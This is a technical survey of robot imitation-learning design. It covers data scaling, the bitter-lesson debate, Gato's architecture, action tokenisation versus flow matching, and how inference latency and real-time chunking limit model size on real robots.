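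*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measures how far a policy falls short of the maximum score in new environments or with new objects. This shortfall followed an approximate power law in each of two quantities, the number of training environments and the number of training objects. When both numbers stayed fixed, adding demonstrations produced no clear power law. These results concern the policy's score, so they do not depend on a link between loss and success. However, each curve has only six points, too few to estimate the constant $E$ reliably, so the researchers left it out.

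*Physical AI* points out that robot recordings are highly correlated, so much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. Another hour in the same kitchen mostly shows the same cupboards and similar movements, which may be why adding hours alone helps less.

The cleanest comparison of training on fewer and more bodies is still the grid-world experiment by Hoepner and colleagues. With the total amount of data held fixed, training on more kinds of agent greatly improved success with unfamiliar agents. Ai and colleagues' walking policy shows that training on many bodies can also work for real robots. Neither result gives a formula for how many bodies a robot arm policy would need.

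Generalist AI likewise says that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. It trained models on eight datasets from different suppliers and collection methods, but its comparison does not give the size of each dataset. Combining two kinds of data from one supplier gave a higher average prediction error than using either alone, but the combination did better on a second measure, which compares the range of actions a model produces with the recorded ones.

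Of the three quantities, the variety of environments and objects has the strongest evidence for helping robots work in new places. More parameters usually improve performance, especially on hard tasks or with very large datasets, but the gain varies widely between experiments. More hours help when data is scarce, as Xiaomi's overfitted models show. Once developers have enough demonstrations from one kitchen, they would probably gain more by recording in another than by continuing in the same one.

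## Design comparisons: what built-in structure adds and what leaving it out costs

Robot data is scarce, and designers can partly make up for this by building knowledge of the problem into the network. DeepMind built little such knowledge into Gato, partly because of an argument from the history of AI that general methods perform better in the long run.

### The bitter lesson as an argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases the argument on four observations about AI research:

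1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which spends more computation on search and learning.

Sutton explains this pattern by arguing that most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, even though its cost falls exponentially. If it were fixed, adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project lasts. He concludes that designers should build in only general methods for discovering things, not the discoveries themselves. Researchers could in principle add knowledge and also pursue methods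 that use more computation, but working on one leaves less time for the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

The evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

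Sutton's argument suited Gato, which was worse than most of its specialists and could not grow much without becoming too slow for the robot. If Sutton is right, faster hardware should help a general design more than a specialised one. But *A Generalist Agent* says only that general models have tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually". That claim is hard to test, because a general model that still trails a specialist may just need more time.

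The lesson is also harder to apply to robots. A chess or Go program can play against itself as fast as its computer allows, so cheaper computation produces more data. But a real robot arm takes 20 seconds to record 20 seconds of experience, however cheap computation becomes.

### The reply: structure saves data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that image recognition, one of the great successes of learning, depends on convolution, which people designed. Without convolution, a network that divides a picture into 64 patches might need examples of a red block in each patch. Brooks expects this would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude.

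Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", yet he also lists symmetries among the things designers should not build in. These statements partly conflict, because convolution builds in a symmetry, and Sutton's essay gives no rule for deciding how much structure is too much.

Brooks also argues that learning only shifts human work to designing the network and assembling the training data. In one well-known failure, a network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, which no person would do, because stop signs are red. Engineers could build in a way to recognise colours under different lighting, or collect a huge set of labelled pictures to teach the network that skill. Brooks considers the second just as much a way of building in knowledge, and wants comparisons to count all the resources used, including electricity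 and human effort. According to KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), the researcher Shimon Whiteson argued that Sutton's supposedly knowledge-free examples took a great deal of human ingenuity.

DeepMind agrees that robot data is scarce but sees this as the reason to build a generalist, which could adapt to a new robot with little data. *A Generalist Agent* notes that no collection of control data compares in size with the text and images on the web, and that a laboratory must record new data and retrain whenever it changes its hardware. Pretraining can reduce the data needed for a new task by using knowledge learned from earlier tasks, while built-in structure does so through knowledge designed into the network. Gato's block-stacking results show that pretraining can reduce this need a lot, but DeepMind did not test how a more structured network would do with the same few demonstrations.

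### What Gato left out and what it kept

Gato has no task labels and relies on observations and prompts instead. It also has no separate output heads (final layers reserved for particular kinds of action) and gets no description of the body it controls, such as the lengths of an arm's segments or the order of its joints. *A Generalist Agent* mentions an earlier policy that did receive a list of hardware properties and transferred to simulated arms it had not trained on and to a real Sawyer, the kind of arm Gato used.

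But DeepMind kept more structure than the phrase "flat sequence of tokens" suggests:

- A small convolutional network encodes each image patch.
- Position codes mark where a patch lies in its image and where an observation lies within its timestep.
- The mu-law formula assumes that small differences between sensor readings matter more near zero.
- DeepMind set some of the data weights by hand. The 28 extra Atari games got the highest weight of any control dataset, 10%, although only the Sokoban puzzle had fewer tokens. Training went over their recordings about 93 times.

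An earlier version of Gato encoded each patch with a small transformer instead of a convolutional encoder and had neither kind of position code. DeepMind found that adding the encoder and the codes improved performance, which fits Sutton's second observation that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. But the paper gives no figures for the improvement and does not separate the effect of the encoder from that of the codes. DeepMind also changed the training data before making these changes, so comparing the two versions' published scores cannot show how much the changes helped.

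The paper describes the whole tokenisation scheme as the one that worked best "at the current scale". A larger model with more data might need less of this built-in structure, but DeepMind did not test that.

### Networks shaped like the body

Walking bodies with different numbers of limbs are a good test of built-in structure. Before Gato, researchers often controlled them with graph neural networks, which have one node for each limb. Each node exchanges messages only with the nodes of connected limbs, so the network has the same shape as the body.

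In *My Body is a Cage* (2020), Kurin, Rocktäschel, Whiteson (the critic of Sutton's essay) and colleagues tested whether this shape helped. They rewired an existing network of this kind in two ways that ignored the real body. It performed as well as before when they connected all the limbs to one central node, but worse when they connected the limbs in a chain, perhaps because messages had further to travel. In a second network, every arrangement they tried ended up performing about equally well.

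Kurin and colleagues then replaced the graph with a transformer, called Amorpheus, in which every limb can draw directly on information from every other. It learned faster than the body-shaped networks and reached higher scores. They suggest this is because information has less distance to travel. In a two-legged walker, information from one foot has to pass through the shin, thigh and torso and down the other leg to reach the other foot, which takes six steps in the graph and one in the transformer. Amorpheus also learned connections that changed as the body moved. In one walker, for example, the other limbs paid most attention to an upper leg when that leg was near the ground.

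*A Generalist Agent* lists this work among Gato's inspirations, and Gato's 38 walkers come from one of the collections of bodies used in it. Gato averaged 62.9% of the expert score on them, but the paper does not compare it with a structured network trained on the same recordings.

Kurin and colleagues' result supports leaving out the connections between limbs, but Amorpheus still received a good deal of information about the body. Its input included each limb's type, position relative to the torso and joint range, and it had one output for each limb. They also trained and tested mostly on the same bodies, in simulators where practice data is easy to generate, whereas the case for structure is strongest when data is scarce or the body is new.

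### A joint graph and a million simulated arms

*OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 400-million-parameter policy, also called OmniAct, on robot arms that were new to it. The policy receives camera images, a written instruction and a description of the arm's joints. Each joint and fingertip gets one token per camera. The token contains the joint's position and axis of motion as seen from that camera, its type and its current angle.

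OmniAct's graph gives the network extra information by letting the number of links between two joints influence how strongly they attend to each other. Any joint can still draw on any other, whereas the body-shaped networks that Kurin and colleagues tested restricted which limbs could communicate.

To get enough variety, the team wrote a program that generates random arms. Only about one in 250 passed the checks that it could grasp objects and didn't collide with itself. A planning program then recorded successful attempts at tasks such as picking things up and opening drawers. This produced about 1.03 million recordings, or 2,740 hours, from 800,196 different arms. The method follows Sutton's approach in one sense, since computation produced the data. It also illustrates Brooks's point, because people had to design the generator, the checks and the planner.

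The main test used 2,000 simulated attempts with arms and scenes held out of training.

| Policy | Training data | Success |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | simulated arms, with joint graph | 63.0% |
| UMI, all cameras | the same recordings, without joint graph | 57.9% |
| OmniAct, fewer bodies | about 100,000 simulated arms, with joint graph | 36.2% |
| UMI, wrist camera only | the same recordings as OmniAct, without joint graph | 21.1% |
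| π0.5 | real recordings from a Franka arm | 17.8% |

OmniAct's 45-point lead over π0.5, a well-known vision-language-action model, is weak evidence that the joint graph helps. The version of π0.5 in this test was trained on DROID, a collection of real recordings from one kind of arm, the Franka, while OmniAct was trained on hundreds of thousands of arms in the same simulator used for the test. Even with a simulated Franka, π0.5 succeeded only 28.2% of the time in a similar test, so unfamiliar scenes probably explain much of its low score.

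UMI with all cameras is the fair comparison for OmniAct. UMI is an existing design for policies that work on different arms, and Fan and colleagues trained it on OmniAct's recordings without the graph. OmniAct, with the graph, scored 5.1 points higher. That gap is several times the standard error, although the team reports only one training run of each. Removing the graph from OmniAct also lowered its score by 5.1 points. The scores match so closely that these are probably the same comparison reported twice.

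Cutting the number of arms to an eighth lowered performance by 26.8 points, about five times as much. But most arms had only one or two recordings, so this also removed most of the data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Hoepner and colleagues did separate them in their grid world, by keeping the total amount of data fixed.

The graph seemed to matter much more on a real arm called OpenYAM, which has a shorter reach than almost all the simulated arms and had a gripper that OmniAct had never seen. OmniAct completed 13 of 20 attempts at moving an object to a target, while UMI with all cameras completed none. MolmoAct2, a model trained on this kind of arm, completed seven. On a real Franka arm, which is more like the simulated ones, OmniAct completed 14 of 20 and UMI 11. Fan and colleagues suggest that varied training is enough for bodies similar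 to those in the data, and that the graph helps with bodies at the edge of that range. This is plausible, but it rests on 20 attempts with one unusual arm.

One result fits Sutton's argument better. On three kinds of task with the unfamiliar arms, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded 41.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for π0.5 and 64.7% for OmniAct, a policy built specifically for this problem. With twice as many steps, GPT-6 Astra reached 54.8%, about ten points below OmniAct. The sample was small, with a standard error of about six points.

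### Three ways to represent an action

Designers must also choose how a network encodes a movement, which affects precision, sequence length and how much the network has to learn.

#### One token per number

Gato's 1,024 bins per number keep the rounding error to about 0.001 at most. Many later robot models use 256 bins, which raises the maximum error to about 0.004. A model that predicts $T$ actions at once, each with $D$ numbers, outputs $T \times D$ tokens, as *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets out. Gato's stacking robot needs five tokens per action, or 100 per second. A pair of arms with 14 numbers per action, moving 50 times a second, needs 700 tokens per second.

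Dividing action values into bins requires no new parts, since the network can use the same output layer for actions as for text. *DFM-VLA* (2026) arranges the vectors for the bins so that the distances between them match the distances between the numbers they represent, which means the network doesn't have to learn the order of the bins.

Binning also works poorly at high sampling rates on real robots. In *FAST*, policies trained on binned one-second chunks made no progress at clearing a table at 20 actions per second or folding shirts at 50. Gato's arm also moved 20 times a second, but Gato predicted only one action at a time, and on the real robot its input did not include its previous action, so it had no earlier action to copy.

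#### Compressed tokens

FAST, the method, shortens the sequence by compressing the whole chunk before the network learns to predict it:

1. It rescales each number in the action so that nearly all the training values lie between −1 and 1.
2. It describes each joint's movement over the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves, using the discrete cosine transform.
3. It multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds to a whole number, which turns most of the fast waves into zeros.
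4. It lists the results for all joints, slowest waves first.
5. It replaces common runs of numbers with single tokens, much as text tokenisers do with common groups of letters.

Suppose a joint's next four positions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With the usual scaling, the transform gives about 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. Multiplying by 10 and rounding leaves 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so two numbers describe the movement with an error of up to 0.02. A larger multiplier would keep more detail but produce more tokens.

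The savings grow with the number of actions per second. At roughly equal accuracy, *FAST* reports these averages for one second of movement:

| Data | Numbers per action | Actions per second | Tokens with 256 bins | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2, one arm | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID, one arm | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table, one arm | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

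FAST has a modest built-in assumption that movements are smooth, which is true of most robot arms. It performed at least as well as a compression method learned by a neural network, and better on some tasks that needed fine control. *FASTer* (2025) combines learned compression with a network that produces tokens in blocks.

A code that reproduces movements more accurately does not always produce a better policy. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, compared several codes in the same set-up. A learned code reproduced the recorded movements more accurately but did not give the best policy, and changes to its tokens disturbed its output more. The result comes from a single random seed, but it makes sense that a policy needs a code in which a slightly wrong token leads to a slightly wrong movement.

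#### Continuous outputs by flow matching

*π0* (2024), a model from the company Physical Intelligence and the predecessor of π0.5, avoids tokens for its output. It produces a chunk of real-valued actions by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. During training, the procedure takes a recorded chunk $A$ and an equally large block of random numbers $\varepsilon$, and mixes them in a random proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

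$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon.$$

The network sees the mixture and the robot's observation $o$, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk. Its loss is

$$\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\|^2.$$

To act, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a small step $\delta$ in the predicted direction, as *ACG* (2025) describes:

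$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o).$$

π0 typically takes ten steps. Several are necessary when experts disagree. Suppose half of them steer to −0.5 and half to 0.5. From pure noise, the best single prediction is the average, 0, which may lead straight into the obstacle. After a small step, the number lies slightly closer to one of the two choices, so the next prediction leans that way, and the remaining steps carry it there.

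A network that predicts continuous actions in one step lacks this ability. *Physical AI* explains that a common version of this method learns the median of each number separately. If three experts each move a different joint and keep the other two still, every median is zero and the robot doesn't move. Gato's shortcut on the real arm, choosing all five numbers at once, has a related weakness because none can depend on the others.

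π0 uses flow matching, which involves no rounding. It also uses one place in the sequence for each action, however many joints the robot has, so one second of shirt folding takes 50 places, about as many as FAST needs. Jack of All Trades also saved space, by using two vectors per timestep. π0's approach requires a separate action network, which starts untrained and has 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters. Gato left out this kind of special output component.

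#### Which works best

*FAST* compared the two newer methods, FAST tokens and flow matching, on the same base model. With less than 50 hours of data for a task, they performed about equally well. On a larger table-clearing dataset, the model with FAST tokens reached high performance in a third as many training steps. Trained on about 10,000 hours of data from many robots, it matched the original π0 with a fifth of the computation and beat a version of π0 given equal training. It also followed written instructions more closely in one test. Flow matching produced actions faster.

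Later papers also report advantages for discrete tokens. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) cites evidence that training with tokens better preserves what the base model learned from text and images. In *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026), models that learned to predict compressed descriptions of actions did 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points better with discrete tokens than with continuous values. However, the continuous version used ordinary regression, so the comparison doesn't cover flow matching. In contrast, *The Compression Gap* (2026) argues that discrete tokens limit how much a policy can gain from a better image encoder.

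The evidence favours compressed tokens for reducing training compute and flow matching for fast, precise movement. Both seem to handle chunks of rapid movement better than Gato's method does, and they do so using built-in structure that Gato lacks.

### A frozen tokeniser for images

Bousmalis and colleagues trained RoboCat's image tokeniser on general photographs, pictures from Gato's control tasks and images of their robots, then froze it. It turns each image into 64 tokens, the same number Gato uses for an image from the stacking robot, so it does not shorten the sequence.

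Unlike Gato's image patches, these tokens can serve as prediction targets. Learning to predict them improved RoboCat's performance. It predicted them five timesteps ahead because consecutive images look almost the same. Bousmalis and colleagues also found that training the tokeniser on a wide range of images helped it handle new ones.

Once a frozen tokeniser discards a small visual detail, the policy cannot recover it. The RoboCat team therefore trained a new tokeniser whenever it added data for the next version of the model. This design does not fit neatly on either side of the dispute over built-in structure, because people chose to separate the tokeniser from the policy, but the tokeniser learned its own codes.

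### Gains and costs

This ledger covers the choices that researchers have tested. DeepMind published no comparison for mu-law or for its hand-set data weights.

| Design choice | Gain | Cost | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task labels | no task list to maintain | similar tasks probably confused | Jack of All Trades scored 99% on one sweeping task and 1% on its near twin |
| No convolutional patch encoder or position codes | simpler design | lower performance, by an unstated amount | earlier and final versions of Gato, in *A Generalist Agent* |
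| No fixed connections between limbs | faster learning and higher scores | none found on simulated walkers | Amorpheus against body-shaped networks, by Kurin and colleagues |
| No joint graph | no need for a model of the robot or exact camera positions | 5.1 points on new simulated arms; 0 of 20 successes instead of 13 on an unusual real arm | OmniAct against UMI with all cameras, by Fan and colleagues |
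| One token per number | no compression step | no progress on two tasks with rapid movements | binning against compressed tokens, in *FAST* |
| Action tokens instead of a separate action network | up to five times less computation for training | slower production of actions | π0 with FAST tokens against π0 with flow matching, in *FAST* |
| Frozen image tokeniser | faster training, and better performance from predicting future images | separate training, repeated when new data arrives | RoboCat, by Bousmalis and colleagues |

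## Timing on real robots: how response speed limits model size

Only one of the 596 control tasks in Gato's training data used a real robot, yet that task determined the size of the network for all of them. *A Generalist Agent* points out that a real arm keeps moving while the network computes its next action, whereas a simulator can pause.

DeepMind's stacking robot takes 20 commands per second, which leaves 0.05 seconds for each. The commands are velocities, so when one is late, the arm presumably continues at its previous speed. At 10 centimetres per second, it travels 5 millimetres between commands, and a command that arrives 0.05 seconds late doubles that distance.

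DeepMind says it stopped at 1.2 billion parameters so that Gato could respond fast enough to control real robots. Gato was cheap to train by the standards of 2022, so DeepMind could have afforded a larger model.

### How Gato ran on the robot

The robot's computer had an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Gato's usual acting loop was too slow on it, so DeepMind changed the loop in two ways.

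DeepMind cut Gato's context from 1,024 tokens to "length 1" but does not state the unit. The unit must be one timestep, because the robot's two camera images alone take up 128 tokens. One timestep from the stacking robot has about 157 tokens, less than a sixth of the usual window.

DeepMind also had the network produce all five numbers of an action in one run. To make this possible, DeepMind replaced the action tokens in the input with zeros during training, so the network learned to predict each number without using the others.

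Gato still took about 0.06 seconds per action, which exceeded the 0.05-second deadline and gave the arm about 17 commands per second instead of 20. The delay probably did little harm, since Gato stacked unfamiliar shapes almost as well as the agent it copied. But blocks mostly lie still until the arm touches them, so stacking is an easy test of response time.

### What the shortcuts cost

A context of one timestep has no room for a demonstration, so Gato had to control the robot without the prompts that identified its tasks elsewhere. The main stacking test did not need a prompt, because every stacking episode in the training data had the same goal. But a prompt could not have switched the robot from stacking red on blue to stacking blue on green, and DeepMind fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for that task.

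With only a single timestep as input, Gato also could not detect whether a block was rolling, because the robot's observations contain images and positions but no speeds. However, the short context prevented self-delusion, in which a model wrongly treats its own past actions as evidence about the task, because the input contained no past actions.

Producing all the numbers at once has a different cost: it can combine two good actions into a bad one. Suppose two joints must both turn left or both turn right to get around an obstacle, and the expert chooses each direction half the time. If the network samples the joints one after the other, the second choice can follow the first:

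$$P(\text{left, right}) = P(\text{left}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{left}) = \tfrac12 \times 0 = 0.$$

If it samples them independently, neither choice can depend on the other:

$$P(\text{left, right}) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14.$$

A mix of right and left is as likely as a matching pair, so half of all samples are movements the expert never makes. If five numbers had to agree, only one sample in 16 would be consistent.

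Sampling joints independently causes fewer mismatches when the expert has a clear preference. If the expert goes left nine times in ten, two joints sampled independently will choose different directions 18% of the time. Gato's real stacking data came from a single agent, which was probably more consistent than a group of people would be. A bad combination lasts only about a twentieth of a second before the network gets a new observation.

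### A rough model of response time

The time a network needs for an action is roughly the number of runs multiplied by the time per run. Each run has to read all the weights from the chip's memory at least once, which gives a lower bound:

$$T \ge n \times \frac{P\,b}{B}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $P$ the number of parameters, $b$ the bytes per parameter (two in the usual 16-bit format) and $B$ the memory bandwidth (the number of bytes the chip can read per second).

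Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, give the RTX 4090's bandwidth as 1.01 terabytes per second. The older RTX 3090 has slightly less. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, list 0.27 terabytes per second for Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit inside a robot. They list 8 terabytes per second for the B100, a data-centre chip. The table gives the minimum time for one run at each bandwidth.

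| Parameters | Size of weights | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 2.4 GB | 8.9 ms | 2.4 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 52 ms | 14 ms | 1.8 ms |
| 50 billion | 100 GB | 370 ms | 99 ms | 12.5 ms |

The RTX 4090 figure for 50 billion parameters is hypothetical, because the card has far too little memory for a model that size. Sampling five numbers one after another multiplies every entry by five. On the RTX 4090, this would take 12 milliseconds for a model of Gato's size, 69 for one with 7 billion parameters and 495 for one with 50 billion. Only the smallest would meet a deadline of 50 milliseconds.

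A single run of Gato took about 60 milliseconds, though, about 25 times the 2.4-millisecond bound in the table. One reason is that the bound leaves out the time spent on arithmetic. A network does about two operations per parameter for each token, which for Gato's 157 tokens takes at least 2.3 milliseconds on an RTX 4090. A full window of 1,024 tokens would take at least 15 milliseconds, so shortening the context saved time.

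Arithmetic still accounts for only a small part of the 60 milliseconds. The bound also omits the time for handling images, sending data and starting each operation on the chip, which can be very large. Ma and colleagues measured this overhead with π0, the flow-matching robot model with about 3 billion parameters. With two cameras, a straightforward program took 106.5 milliseconds on an RTX 4090. They cut this to 27.3 milliseconds, against a theoretical minimum of 20.6. The largest saving came from recording the sequence of more than a thousand operations once and replaying it on the chip, which roughly halved the time.

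π0 also shows where the weight-reading bound works. Its small action network has 300 million parameters and runs ten times per chunk, so reading its weights takes at least 5.9 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues' more detailed calculation gives 6.5, and they measured 11. The large part runs only once but has to process 512 image tokens, so arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running such models, also reports measurements that fit a fixed cost plus a cost per step, in one case 32.6 milliseconds plus 5.8 for each step.

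Slow software therefore probably accounted for a large part of Gato's size limit. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed π0.5, which is about as large as π0, on the same type of card as Gato's. With standard software, 99% of runs finished within 132 milliseconds, and with optimised software, within 66. The optimised time is close to Gato's 60 milliseconds, although π0.5 has nearly three times as many parameters. Better software might have allowed DeepMind to double or triple Gato's size, but not to approach the size of GPT-3.

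### Action chunks

π0.5 also produces many actions per run, while Gato produced one. At 50 actions per second, a chunk of 50 covers a full second. If the robot executes 25 of them before it switches to a new chunk, the model has half a second to compute, ten times as long as Gato had.

A longer chunk adds little time if the model produces all its actions in parallel. Jiang and colleagues calculate that lengthening a chunk from 50 actions to 250 would increase π0's response time by only 11%. A 50-action chunk for two arms contains 700 numbers, and they estimate that producing these one at a time on a B100 would take about 100 times as long as producing them in parallel.

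The drawback is that the robot acts on older information. If it executes $H$ actions from each chunk, and the computation takes as long as $L$ actions, the average age of the observation behind an action is

$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

control steps. With 20 actions per second, five actions per chunk and a response time of 0.1 seconds, this comes to four steps, or 0.2 seconds. An object moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 2 centimetres in that time.

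Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such delays in simulated robot-arm tasks by making the target objects move and adding artificial delays, during which the arm paused. With π0.5 and a target speed of 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds reduced success at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at grasping a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. The plate task is more sensitive to delay because the bowl must land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. With nearly motionless targets, even a delay of 0.2 seconds changed the results by only a few percentage points, which supports the view that Gato's overrun mattered little.

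Some of the harm came from the pauses, which slowed the arm so much that it fell behind its target. A program can avoid them by computing the next chunk of actions while the robot executes the current one. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, this raised π0.5's success rate at dropping an object into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%, but raised that of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 only from 30% to 32%.

Frequent updates can make up for a delay. With the plate moving at 12.5 centimetres per second, π0.5 succeeded 51.5% of the time when it had no delay but executed five actions per chunk. With a delay of 0.05 seconds and a new chunk at every step, it succeeded 70% of the time.

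### Real-time chunking

When the robot computes its next chunk of actions while still moving, the new chunk may not fit the old one. For example, the old chunk may take the arm over an obstacle while the new one takes it underneath. Switching between them halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging them may send the arm straight into the obstacle. Independent sampling has the same problem of combining two good plans into a bad one.

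Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with a method called real-time chunking:

1. The program estimates how many actions, $d$, the robot will execute before the next chunk is ready. It uses the longest recent delay.
2. It fixes the first $d$ actions of the new chunk to those in the old one, since the robot will carry them out anyway.
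3. It steers the following actions towards the old chunk, with a pull that weakens for actions further in the future.
4. It leaves the last $s$ actions, which extend beyond the old chunk, free to follow the new observation.

For a chunk of $H$ actions, the pull on action $i$ in step 3 is

$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}, \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

With $H = 16$, $d = 4$ and $s = 5$, actions 0 to 3 have a weight of 1. The weight then falls from 0.71 for action 4 to 0.01 for action 10, and is zero for the last five. The method resembles filling in the missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. It works with existing flow-matching models without further training.

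Black and colleagues tried the method with π0.5 on two-armed robots at 50 actions per second. The tasks included striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The method's extra computation raised the model's response time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. With the local network delay included, the robot executed about six actions before each new chunk arrived. The team then added 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of artificial delay, which raised this to about 11 or 16 actions.

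Even the longest delay did not reduce how quickly robots using real-time chunking completed their tasks. Robots that paused between chunks got steadily slower as the delay increased. When the program averaged overlapping chunks instead, the added delays made the arms shake so badly that they triggered the safety stop. Even after the team subtracted the pauses, robots using real-time chunking finished tasks sooner than robots that paused, which suggests that real-time chunking led to fewer mistakes.

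The method requires $d \le s \le H - d$, so the delay can be at most half a chunk, or half a second for π0.5. The method keeps the movement smooth but does not make the robot react sooner. With 16 fixed actions, new camera images cannot change the movement for about a third of a second. None of the six tasks involved catching or intercepting anything.

Catching a falling object requires the model itself to be fast. Ma and colleagues trained π0 to close a gripper on a falling pen. The camera took 30 images per second, which gave the model 33 milliseconds for each, and their optimised software let it process every one. The gripper caught the pen in every attempt, with a total reaction time of less than 0.2 seconds, about as fast as an average person.

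### A slow large model guiding a fast small one

Designers can also run different parts of a model at different speeds. *Helix* describes a system that the robotics company Figure built for its humanoid robots. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters runs seven to nine times a second. It takes in an image, the state of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a spoken or written command. From these it produces a single vector that summarizes what the robot should do. A second network, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest vector with newer images and produces 200 actions a second for the arms, hands, head and torso.

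This works because running the large model less often reduces how much data must be read each second. At 16 bits per parameter, running the large model eight times a second requires reading at least 112 gigabytes per second, and running the small one 200 times a second requires at least 32. Running the large model 200 times a second would require at least 2,800, ten times what a Jetson Thor can read.

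In operation, the small network always works with a slightly outdated vector, so Figure trained the two networks with a matching time gap between their inputs. Figure reports that Helix can pick up thousands of unfamiliar household objects and runs as fast as its quickest single-task policies, but it gives no success rates.

Nvidia's GR00T N1 is split in a similar way. Its slow part has 1.34 billion parameters, according to *Part III* of an online survey of humanoid robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics puts the large model in a data centre and a small action decoder on the robot.

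Splitting a model saves little time if the fast part remains large. Jiang and colleagues calculate that if π0's language model ran only five times a second on a Jetson Thor, the remaining parts could run just 28 times a second, up from 19. Those parts, the image encoder and the ten-step action network, still take 32 milliseconds. Helix is fast because its second network is small. Black and colleagues list this size limit as a drawback of such designs, along with the need for a special training procedure.

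### Remote computers and faster chips

A robot can also send its camera images to a more powerful computer elsewhere, if the network connection is fast enough. Wen and colleagues compared four set-ups for π0.5 on a simulated task, setting a bowl on a plate moving at 7.5 centimetres per second, with estimated network delays. For each set-up, they chose the best way of scheduling the chunks.

| Where the model runs | Response time | Success |
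|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor inside the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| RTX 4090 nearby, over Wi-Fi 7 | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| H100 shared with other robots, over 5G | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| H100 in a distant data centre | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The nearby computer did best, even though the H100 is a much faster chip. The shared H100 responded almost as quickly but could serve each robot only five times a second. With the distant data centre, the network accounted for 200 milliseconds of the 218-millisecond response time, so a faster chip would hardly have helped.

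Without network delay, response speed depends heavily on the chip. With the same optimised software, π0.5 took 66 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, 33 on an RTX 4090 and 18 on an H100. Jiang and colleagues also calculated speeds for hypothetical larger versions of π0. One with 81 billion parameters, nearly 70 times Gato's size, could run 9.6 times a second on a single B100. With chunks of 50 actions, this would be enough for 50 actions a second. The estimate is optimistic, since real software reached only 73–83% of the calculated speed when they tested their method on an RTX 4090.

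### Model sizes and control rates in 2026

These techniques let developers choose model size and control rate more independently than DeepMind could in 2022.

| System | Parameters | Time per run | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato, 2022 | 1.2 billion | 60 ms | about 17 |
| π0.5 with real-time chunking, 2025 | about 3 billion | 97 ms | 50 |
| Helix, 2025 | 7 billion and 80 million | 110–140 ms and 5 ms | 200 |
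| Balance controller of Helix 02, 2026 | 10 million | 1 ms | 1,000 |

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third, even faster network that controls the robot's balance. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Some developers keep the whole model small. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a robot model that needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory and, after optimisation, takes 7.4 milliseconds per run on an RTX 4090. That allows more than 130 runs a second, so the sensors, communication and motors are more likely than the model to limit the robot's response speed. The robot in *Pixel* (2026) uses a version of real-time chunking and typically runs its policy on a laptop with an RTX 5090.

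Newer robot models are much larger than Gato. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) introduces an open model with 7 billion parameters, which runs up to four times as fast as the previous best open model on one leaderboard. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) reports on a model with 50 billion. If all its weights are active and stored at 16 bits, each run takes at least 12.5 milliseconds on a B100. At that speed, it could control a robot in real time with action chunks, but it would need a data-centre chip.

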